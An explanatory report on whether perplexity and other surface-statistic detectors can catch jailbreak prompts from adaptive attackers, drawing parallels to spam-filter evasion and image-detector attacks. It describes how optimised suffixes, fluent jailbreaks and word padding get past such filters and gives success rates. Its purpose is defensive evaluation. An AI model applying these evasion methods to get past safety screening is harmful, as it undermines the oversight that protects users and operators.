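# Can Surface Statistics of Prompts Reliably Flag Jailbreak Attempts Against Adaptive Attackers?

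## Jailbreaks, surface statistics and attackers who adapt

Chatbot companies train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. One common defence is a detector that examines each prompt before it reaches the model and flags suspicious ones. The detectors that need the least computation ignore what a prompt asks for. They compute a surface statistic, a number derived from the text without judging its meaning, such as its length, the share of symbols in it, or how badly a language model predicts it. The question is whether such numbers can reliably flag jailbreak attempts once attackers know about them and change their prompts to avoid detection.

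Surface statistics alone can't reliably flag jailbreak attempts by attackers who adapt. They work very well against the gibberish that search algorithms produce, as long as the attacker ignores the detector, but they protect much less once the attacker adapts. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) put a filter for rare word pairs in front of ten open models. The strongest attack, adapted to the filter, still succeeded 82% of the time on average, against 89% with no filter. Attackers who write in ordinary prose don't even need to adapt. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested such prompts against a perplexity filter, which flagged none in 3,000 records. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Surface statistics are therefore more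 useful as a first screen that takes little compute, or as one signal among several.

### Two ways to build a jailbreak

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes by choosing one token at a time according to those probabilities. It produces refusals the same way. Safety training makes the opening words of a refusal likely after a harmful request, and a jailbreak has to make them unlikely again.

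The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The formal definition in Boreiko and colleagues also requires the jailbreak to keep the intent of the original request. This condition matters for detection because the attacker wants the same forbidden answer but can change everything else about the prompt, and a surface statistic measures only what the attacker can change.

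One way to use that freedom is to leave the request unchanged and add text to it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. GCG appends a string of tokens to the harmful request, then repeatedly tries replacements and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply. The result is an optimised suffix, which usually reads as gibberish because the search doesn't reward making sense. GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, a small open model of the time. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial models that the attackers could not inspect, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though only 2.1% on Claude. Those models are long out of date, but the transfer is still important because attackers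 can search for suffixes on a model they run themselves.

A fluent jailbreak is written in ordinary language. It might set up a role-play or falsely claim that the user has permission to see the answer. Pratap and colleagues' working definition requires that the prompt read as natural prose, with statistics in the range of ordinary text, and that it contain no short stretch whose removal would stop it from working. A fluent jailbreak depends on its whole framing, whereas removing the suffix from a GCG prompt leaves only the bare harmful request, which the model will probably refuse.

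Fluent jailbreaks are not always written by hand. NIST describes set-ups in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another and a judge scores the results, so fluent attacks can also be produced in bulk. It also lists jailbreaks that fit neither pattern, such as requests in a cipher or an encoding, which look strange although no search algorithm produced them.

### Perplexity

The surface statistic that researchers have studied most is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

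perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token, having read the ones before it. The formula takes the logarithm of each probability, averages them, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This is equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the typical token had a probability of about one in a thousand. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated over 1,400 optimised suffixes with GCG and found that nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

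Two properties of the formula cause trouble later. Because it averages, a long stretch of normal text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Take a suffix of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. Alone it has a perplexity of 10,000. Put it after 180 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and the perplexity of the whole prompt is about 20. (Hence windowed perplexity, the highest perplexity in any short stretch of a prompt.)

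Perplexity also depends on both the text and the model used to compute it, so cut-offs set with different models are not interchangeable. Alon and Kamfonas computed perplexity with GPT-2, an early open model, and found that a cut-off of about 1,000 worked best. Boreiko and colleagues used a much cruder model that only counts pairs of neighbouring tokens, and set their cut-off at 38,276.

High perplexity also doesn't prove that a prompt is an attack. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, some innocent prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and high scores occurred in prompts with code, mathematics, misspelled English or other languages.

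### From a number to an alarm

A statistic needs a threshold before it can serve as a detector. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to choose one. The defender scores a set of innocent prompts and picks the value that only a chosen share of them exceed. With 200 innocent prompts and an accepted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold goes just under the ten highest scores. The detector then flags every prompt that scores above it. Because this procedure uses no attack prompts, the defender sets the false-alarm rate first and then finds out how many attacks the detector catches.

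A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent prompts it flags. Each is calculated within one group, so neither depends on how common attacks are. The base rate is the share of all incoming prompts that are attacks. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and it depends on the other three quantities. When attacks are rare, most flagged prompts can be innocent even if the false-positive rate is low.

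This makes precision measured in a laboratory a poor guide to precision in a live service. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested detectors on equal numbers of attacks and innocent prompts. That is a good way to measure detection, but attacks make up less than half of an ordinary chatbot's traffic.

A false-positive budget holds only for the kind of prompts used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set a windowed-perplexity threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, but it flagged 12–17% of prompts from real chatbot users. When they reset the threshold on real prompts, false alarms fell to roughly 5%, but the detector then caught only 12–25% of attacks, averaged over twelve jailbreak families, even though none of the attackers had adapted. It was weak mainly against fluent prompts, whereas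 on three of the four models tested it caught every attack in one suffix-based family.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate always belongs to some particular attacker, and the most important fact about that attacker is how much they know.

The weakest attacker designs attacks for the unprotected model and doesn't know that a detector exists. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of detectors for manipulated images, call this the zero-knowledge adversary. A stronger attacker can't see inside the system but can send prompts, watch which ones get through and adjust. The strongest attacker knows the detector fully, including its statistic and threshold, and can run a private copy to search for attacks that also pass it. NIST calls querying without inside knowledge black-box access and full knowledge white-box access, with gray-box cases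 in between. An adaptive attacker is anyone who knows or probes the detector and changes the attack to pass it.

Carlini and Wagner also describe an intermediate case that applies fairly well to surface statistics. Their limited-knowledge adversary knows what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but has no access to it. The adversary therefore builds a substitute, attacks that, and hopes the same attacks work on the real detector. This should be easy for a perplexity filter, because anyone can download an open model and compute perplexities with it. The only important unknowns are which model the defender picked and what threshold they set.

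Researchers disagree about how strong an attacker a defence should face. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, argue that assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the system is too strict in many scenarios. Commercial companies keep their models and detectors secret, and someone with full access to an open model can retrain it to stop refusing instead of jailbreaking it. Jain and colleagues would rather test defences against attackers with limited computing power. GCG already takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than comparable attacks on image systems, so they think a defence that increases the computation further is worth having even if it can be beaten. NIST is stricter and calls for tests against strong adaptive attacks, citing a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers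 but failed against stronger ones.

The argument that filters make attacks harder is fair, but it depends on the attack algorithms available at the time. Boreiko and colleagues later measured an 82% success rate for an attacker with full knowledge of the filter. Since anyone can compute these statistics, the stricter standard of testing against attackers who know the filter seems right.

Tests with attackers who ignore the detector can prove a defence inadequate, but passing them is very little evidence that it would stop an attacker who adapts. Pratap and colleagues used publicly circulating jailbreaks that had not been tuned against any defence, reasoning that any adequate defence should stop them.

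### Counting a successful evasion

Getting past the detector is only half of what an attacker needs, because the model may still refuse. A prompt can also win over the model and trip the alarm. The number that matters combines the two:

successful evasion = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

Here the attack success rate is the share of attempts that draw the forbidden answer, whether or not the detector flags them. Zhang and colleagues multiply this rate by the share of attacks the detector misses, and report the product for several detectors. One, HiddenDetect, reads the model's internal state. Attacks tuned against it drew harmful answers from a Llama 2 model 81% of the time, and the detector flagged 4% of them. That gives 0.81 × 0.96, or a 78% chance that an attack draws a harmful answer and goes undetected.

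The multiplication is safe only under certain conditions. Both rates have to come from the same attacks. The filter of Boreiko and colleagues stops practically all of the strongest attack in its original form, while the adapted form gets through. Multiply the success rate of the adapted attack by the pass rate of the original one and the answer is close to zero, when the true figure is 82%. (Their 82% already counts only prompts that pass the filter, so it needs no further correction.)

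The two outcomes also have to be independent, or the detection rate has to be measured on successful attacks alone. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, 50 fool the model and 50 are flagged. The formula gives 25 successful evasions, but the true number is zero if the detector flagged exactly the 50 that fooled the model, and 50 if it flagged the other 50. Boreiko and colleagues found that the most effective attacks on one Llama 2 model tended to have the highest perplexity, so success and detection may well be correlated when the detector uses surface statistics.

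The success rate is also imprecise, because it depends on a judgment about whether each answer was harmful. In most studies, an automatic judge decides. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that such a judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of harm that a person could act on. Success rates from studies that use different judges are not strictly comparable.

### What "reliably" means

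A reliable detector has to catch the kinds of attack in use today, including fluent jailbreaks as well as optimised suffixes, and keep catching them after attackers adapt. It also has to block few enough harmless prompts that the people who run the service keep it switched on.

The acceptable false positive rate is a matter of judgment. Jain and colleagues thought that blocking one innocent prompt in ten would be untenable. Tehabsim and colleagues report results at a 5% rate mainly for comparison with earlier work, and treat 1% as closer to what a deployed system needs.

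The detector also has to catch attacks and let innocent prompts through at the same threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues tightened the false-positive budget for windowed perplexity from 5% to 1%, its average detection rate fell to between 9% and 17%, even against attackers who were not trying to evade it.

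## Spam filters and the senders who learned to pass them

Email filters faced adaptive attackers about twenty years before jailbreak detectors did. The filters of the early 2000s also relied on surface statistics, counting the words in a message without analyzing its meaning. Researchers soon found that a spammer could often get past them by adding a few dozen innocent words. Email filtering became usable anyway, seemingly in large part because filters also used information outside the text.

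### Adding up the evidence of words

The programmer Paul Graham described the best-known early design in his essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, counted how often each word appeared in each set, and used the counts to calculate the probability that a message containing a given word was spam. The word "sex" scored 0.97. Words such as "though" and "tonight", which are rare in spam, scored low and made a message less likely to be classed as spam. To judge a new message, the filter combines the fifteen word probabilities furthest from 0.5 into one probability, and treats the message as spam if the result exceeds 0.9.

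The combination treats each word as independent evidence. Real words aren't independent ("credit" and "card" tend to turn up together), hence the name naive Bayes. In return, the arithmetic is simple. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score as a sum:

log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

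The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then adds a fixed weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and a message contains two words with a spam probability of 0.99 each. Each word multiplies the odds of spam by 99, so the odds are 9,801 to 1, and a filter with Graham's threshold blocks the message. The sender then adds words with a spam probability of 0.1, each of which divides the odds by 9. After three such words, the odds are about 13 to 1, a probability of 0.93, and the filter still blocks the message. After four, they are about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60, and the filter lets the message through, even though the sales pitch is unchanged. Perplexity has a similar weakness because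 it is an average.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones, though he had trained and tested it on his own mail. One message got through because it happened to mention several programming languages and a friend's surname. He doubted that spammers could do this on purpose, because the most innocent words are different for each recipient. Graham argued in *So Far, So Good* that random words wouldn't help much either, since they are about as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail.

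He did consider spammers who knew exactly how the filter worked, and concluded that they would have to make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail. This overstates the difficulty. The filter adds up weights, so a spammer only needs to include enough innocent words to bring the total below the threshold.

### How many words it takes

In 2004, John Graham-Cumming tested two ways of beating POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter he had written, and he described the results in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. His second method used feedback. He sent 10,000 messages to a single user, used remote images to learn which ones had arrived, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the results. That filter identified a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile.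 An email program can easily block this method by not loading remote images, which cuts off the feedback.

Other filters were weaker, even against a sender with no feedback. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. They tested these on two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, trained on a pool of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", accepted 943 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common English words added, and all 1,000 with 200. Random dictionary words were less effective, with SpamBayes accepting none of the versions with 100 words and 858 of those with 400. After Wittel and Wu added the original spam message to the training data, SpamBayes still accepted 735 of the versions with 100 common words.

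This is weak evidence about filters in general, because every version came from the same message. Graham-Cumming also reports the criticism that the test messages had minimal headers, the lines that record a message's sender and route. Most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers.

Lowd and Meek ran a much larger study. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to different users. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights, but its weights are set to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both filters to a false-positive rate of 10%, partly because users had mislabelled some messages, and calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

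Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Adding common English words got messages past the filter, but it took about 850 to 2,100 of them. Without feedback from the filter, the best method was to pick words common in public collections of ordinary text and rare in public collections of spam. Senders who could submit test messages to the filter needed far fewer words.

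| What the sender could do | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 | 149 |
| A few thousand test messages | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Tens of thousands of test messages | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Under attack it was easier to beat, because it gave some innocent words very large weights and a sender with enough test messages could find those words. A defender who chooses between two detectors by their accuracy on unmodified attacks can therefore pick the one that is easier to evade. Lowd and Meek also briefly tried a false-positive rate of 5% and found the filters more vulnerable, which is the same trade-off that limits perplexity thresholds.

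Whether 60,000 test messages is a lot depends on how many messages the spammer can then get through. Lowd and Meek consider even 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek proved that the weakness extends beyond these two filters. Their result covers any filter that adds up fixed weights for the presence or absence of words, provided every change is equally undesirable to the sender. A sender who starts with one blocked message and one accepted message can always find a version of the blocked message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Working out which words the filter counts for or against a message can be computationally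 intractable, but the sender doesn't need to know which words those are to get through.

### What retraining restored

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found that only frequent retraining of the filter worked. Once spammers overuse an innocent word, the retrained filter learns to associate it with spam.

To test this, they padded spam with words from the lists they had found, stopping as soon as a message got through. Naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when the words came from the list that was easier to build, and 87% less when they came from the better list. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less with either list. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 messages in which the spam carried this padding, giving those messages extra weight. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack, and in most cases slightly more.

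The filters recovered almost completely after retraining, but the spammers in this experiment kept using the old word lists against them. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they "assume (and hope!)" that a defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

They also considered detecting the padding itself, since a list of unrelated words is conspicuous. They rejected this because a spammer could copy paragraphs with many of the right words from the internet, or use a language model to write sentences around those words, though the latter was mostly hypothetical in 2005.

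### A game in which each change has a price

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to anticipate the spammer's response by modelling filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. The sender gains something when a spam message gets through, but loses something for each change made to it. This loss might represent the effort of adding a word, or the drop in sales when a pitch becomes less direct.

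For a message that the filter would block, let the gap be the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. The sender's best plan is to

minimise Σ (cost of each change), subject to Σ (drop in score from each change) ≥ gap

and to carry out that plan only if the total cost is less than the gain from getting through. If every word costs the same to add, this means adding the most innocent words first. A message far above the threshold may not be worth disguising at all.

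The filter can use the same reasoning. When a message arrives, it considers which spam messages a sender would have disguised as exactly this one, and adds up their probabilities:

P(message seen | spam) = Σ P(original | spam), over all originals that the sender would turn into this message

The filter treats spam as unaltered if it needed no disguise or wasn't worth disguising. A message just below the spam threshold now looks suspicious if it contains several of the innocent words most useful to spammers, because the disguise that requires the least effort produces such messages.

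Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary naive Bayes filter with one designed to anticipate the sender's changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest of their three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when the sender changed nothing and all 481 when the sender could add up to 20 words. The other filter missed 93 despite the added words and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well when the sender replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 spam messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

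The drop from 481 to 93 depends on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and gains, but the sender believes the filter is still the ordinary one. Lowd and Meek criticised the model for assuming that the sender knows everything about the original filter and nothing about the adjustment. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in a simplified version of the game, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The sender used the most innocent words, the filter stopped treating them as innocent, the sender dropped them, and the filter began treating them as innocent again. The filter that anticipated the sender did better than naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept switching between two levels.

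### Poisoning the training data

A filter that learns from incoming mail also learns from mail that attackers send. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this to make SpamBayes block legitimate messages. Their attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. The defender correctly labels it as spam, and at the next retraining the filter learns that ordinary words are signs of spam. If enough legitimate mail disappears, users will probably switch the filter off.

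An attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Each attack message contained about 90,000 words from online discussion groups, so the 1% figure understates the effort. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

A less noticeable version of the attack targets one message the attacker expects the victim to receive, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues sent 300 attack messages to an inbox with 5,000 messages. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 target messages.

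They tested two defences. One measures how much each new message would harm the filter's accuracy and leaves the harmful ones out of training. In a small trial it caught every message in the broad attack and rejected no ordinary spam, but it could not detect the targeted attack, which affects only how the filter classifies a message that hasn't arrived yet. The other defence resets the thresholds after each retraining. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure".

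Poisoning a filter so that it lets spam through can be much harder. Graham-Cumming tried this by flooding a filter with one-word spam messages. It took 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered.

A perplexity filter with a fixed model and a fixed threshold has no training data to poison. But a defender who regularly resets the threshold using live prompts to keep false alarms down takes on some of the risk of poisoning, because attackers can send some of those prompts.

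### Evidence from outside the text

Graham's filter already counted words in the headers as well as the message body. The headers included server names and the route a message had taken, which Graham expected spammers to find harder to disguise than their sales pitch. Large email providers have gone much further in using information from outside the message body.

One kind of evidence is authentication, which lets the receiving server check whether a message really comes from the domain it names. A domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (a standard called SPF), attach a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM), and tell receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks (DMARC). Authentication allows a provider to link a sender to a record of past behaviour, but it doesn't show that a message is wanted, since spammers can register domains too.

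Recipients supply much of that record when they report spam. According to a summary of Google's rules by Leave Me Alone, an unsubscribing service, Google calculates each sender's complaint rate daily and advises senders to stay below 0.1% and avoid reaching 0.3%. Enough complaints can put a spammer over these limits no matter how the messages are worded.

User reports also keep the filters up to date. In 2024 Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* described a language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that blocked 20% more spam than before and let Google check about a thousand times as many user-reported messages each day. In an older ITPro article, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, Google manager Andy Wen says the company combines thousands of signals with checks on attachments and signatures of known malware. Gmail also considers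 whether a correspondent is an existing contact.

The economics of bulk mail magnify these effects. Graham put the response rate to spam at 15 per million messages at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Spam was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing. At 15 replies per million, a spammer facing a filter that stops 99.9% of messages has to send about 67 million to get one reply. A filter can therefore miss some spam and still make the business unprofitable. Every innocent phrase that replaces part of the sales pitch probably lowers the response rate further.

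### Spam written by language models

The text of an email has become weaker evidence that it is spam. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) describes a study by the security company Barracuda and two universities, which found that language models were writing 51% of spam by April 2025. Attackers used the models to remove typing errors and bad grammar. CybersecAsia reports that they also generated several versions of the same message to see which got past defences or attracted replies, though their overall tactics had changed little. One of the researchers, Asaf Cidon of Columbia University, told Shein that AI-written spam was no cause for worry as long as it remained text. But the study examined only malicious emails that Barracuda had detected, so it can't show how many got through.

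In tests, filters that judge the text have done worse on emails written or rewritten by a language model. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites work in which rewriting phishing emails with a language model substantially lowered detection by Gmail, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint.

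Replacing word counts with neural networks doesn't remove the problem. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reviews an attack that cut the accuracy of deep-learning classifiers on a standard set of emails from 99% to 40% by making small changes to individual characters.

Some detectors generalise to attacks unlike those in their training data. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier model trained only on older phishing and harmless mail. It reached an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 91% on 333 targeted phishing emails written by a language model. But machine authorship is a poor warning sign, since most AI-generated content is harmless, as the email security company Sublime Security notes.

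Results for complete email services vary widely. In a test reported by Teesside University, researchers sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to three providers. Yahoo blocked 90%, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%. Google stated in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts.

Both figures could be right, because they describe different attackers. Google's figure covers all attempts, most of which probably come from bulk campaigns. A researcher who sends a few dozen new messages generates no complaints and has no bad record, so the filter has little to judge besides the text. Sixty-three messages are too few to estimate Gmail's overall performance, but the test suggests how much protection the filter provides without evidence from outside the text.

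### How far the comparison holds

Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot is more like the sender of those 63 emails than like a bulk spammer. A spammer needs millions of deliveries, but a jailbreaker may want only one forbidden answer, so a patient one can tolerate a much higher failure rate. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

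Jailbreaks also differ from spam in their audience. Spam has to persuade a person, so disguising it reduces sales, whereas a jailbreak only has to work on a language model, and optimised suffixes succeed even though they read as gibberish. Changing a jailbreak to pass a filter may still make it less effective on the model, which is the kind of trade-off Dalvi and colleagues describe, but the loss was small in Boreiko and colleagues' tests of a word-pair filter.

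Jailbreakers also get feedback more easily than spammers. A chatbot normally answers or refuses within seconds, while an email provider can hide from a spammer whether a message arrived. Few jailbreakers would send 60,000 test prompts to get one answer, but they may not have to against a perplexity filter, because they can compute similar scores on their own computers. They also face one detector for all users. Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter partly because spammers would find it hard to tune messages against thousands of different ones.

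Retraining worked best against spam, but it does little for a perplexity filter, which only measures how unusual a text is. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, so it can learn that a particular word has become suspicious. A perplexity filter can't be adjusted in the same way to catch a jailbreak written in ordinary prose. If its threshold is lowered far enough to catch that prompt, it will also block ordinary prose from everyone else.

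Sender reputation carries over better to jailbreak detection. Chatbot companies can link prompts to accounts and accumulate weak evidence about each account. However, an attacker who needs only a few attempts, or can easily open new accounts, leaves much less of a record than a bulk mailer.

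## Detectors of unusual images under attack

A perplexity filter flags text that a model of ordinary text predicts badly. Image researchers call this approach out-of-distribution detection, meaning the recognition of inputs unlike those a system was built on. They had tried it on images for years, with discouraging results, before perplexity filters for prompts appeared in 2023. Image models often assigned a higher likelihood (the image counterpart of low perplexity) to strange images than to familiar ones, and detectors of deliberately altered images mostly failed once the attacker took them into account.

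### Likelihood as a measure of strangeness

A generative model of images assigns a likelihood to any picture, much as a language model does to any text. Some of these models even work the same way, predicting each colour value from the ones before it. The obvious detector trains such a model on ordinary images and flags any picture with a likelihood below some threshold. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension:

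bits per dimension = −(1/d) log₂ p(image)

where d is the number of colour values in the image, or 3,072 for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. This is the logarithm of perplexity, with colour values in place of tokens. A high number means that the model predicts the image badly.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this detector can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used it to score SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits per dimension (a perplexity of about 11), and the house numbers averaged 2.39 (about 5). A detector that flags badly predicted images would therefore have flagged the animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

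The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. The effect did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gave animals and vehicles a lower likelihood.

Their explanation is that house numbers have roughly the same average colours as the training photographs but vary less around that average. Reduced to a single dimension, their approximation is

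difference in average log-likelihood ≈ ½ × curvature × (variance of new images − variance of training images)

The log-likelihood has negative curvature near a peak. If the new images vary less than the training images, the difference in variance is also negative, so the product of the two is positive and the new images score higher. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, but it correctly predicts that making a photograph greyer raises its likelihood. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

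Perplexity should have a similar blind spot, because simple, repetitive text is easy to predict whatever it asks for.

### Three attempts at repair

The first repair assumes that the background of an image drowns out its content. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second model on copies of the training images with randomly altered pixels. The alterations destroy the objects in the picture but leave the general background statistics, so the second model learns only the background. The score is a likelihood ratio:

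score = log p(image under the main model) − log p(image under the background model)

If both models capture the background equally well, it cancels out and the score reflects the content.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unusual image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, random guessing has 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 is systematically wrong. For distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.93. It helped much less on a more practical problem, recognising DNA from classes of bacteria that the model had never seen, where the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.76. According to *Resultant* (2024), the likelihood ratio helps only if the background model gives unusual images a higher likelihood, on average, than ordinary ones.

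Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blamed the complexity of the image instead. They measured complexity by compressing each image without loss and recording the size of the file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, file size and likelihood had a correlation stronger than −0.9, so the file size alone would have made almost as good (or bad) a detector as the model. Their score subtracts one from the other:

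score = bits per dimension under the model − bits per dimension after compression

This raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.08 to 0.95. But for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs much like CIFAR-10, the AUROC was only 0.74 with Glow and 0.54 with another model. The problem persists in later models, since *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models.

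*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out that these two repairs both compare an image's likelihood under the model of ordinary images with its likelihood under a stand-in for the unusual ones. The defender therefore has to guess what unusual inputs will look like, which is risky when an attacker chooses them.

The third repair changes what counts as ordinary. Suppose a model treats the 3,072 colour values as independent draws from bell curves centred on mid-grey. The single most likely image is plain grey, but the model will practically never generate it. Nearly every image it generates lies about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations away, because there are vastly more images at that distance than near the centre. Statisticians call this region the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep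 Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low:

flag if |−log p(input) − average of −log p on ordinary inputs| > threshold

For a batch of images, the test uses the batch average. It worked in several cases where plain likelihood had failed, but its performance on the same pair of image collections varied drastically between models. Serrà and colleagues object that it is limited to batches of inputs of the same type. A chatbot, however, has to judge prompts that arrive one at a time from different people.

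The test also can't detect unusual data whose typical set lies inside the model's. With house numbers this overlap would happen only by chance, but an attacker would aim for it. A perplexity filter could copy the test by also flagging prompts that are unusually predictable, and the attacker would then have to keep a prompt's perplexity within a range instead of just below a maximum.

### Ten detectors of altered images

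Those experiments used ordinary image collections that nobody had designed to fool a detector. Carlini and Wagner studied the harder case of adversarial examples, images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. They attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers, using handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested each of their three levels of attacker knowledge, from an attacker unaware of the detector to one with full access to it.

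The ten detectors fall into four groups:

| Detectors | What they look for | Attacks that ignore the detector | Attacks adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifiers (3) | Patterns learned from examples of altered images | Two caught at least 98% on digits, but catching 70% on photographs meant flagging 40% of innocent ones | All three failed, with changes 5–34% larger |
| Principal components (3) | Changes along directions in which natural images hardly vary | One worked on digits and failed on photographs | All three failed |
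| Distribution tests (2) | Statistical differences from natural images | One failed on both; the other worked only on digits | The one that worked on digits failed, with changes 86% larger |
| Randomising or blurring (2) | Labels that don't survive a disturbance | Randomising caught 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | Randomising failed, with changes up to five times larger; blurring failed at no extra cost |

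The adapted attacks searched for a small change that would fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner measured how hard each detector was to evade by how much larger the change had to be. By this measure, five of the ten detectors made the classifier no more secure, three made it slightly more secure, and two helped only on simple images. Even when the change had to be five times larger, people could not distinguish the altered photographs from the originals by eye.

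An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well. Against one of the second classifiers, the attacker trained a substitute on separate data and altered digits to fool it. Those digits also fooled the real system 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed without a detector.

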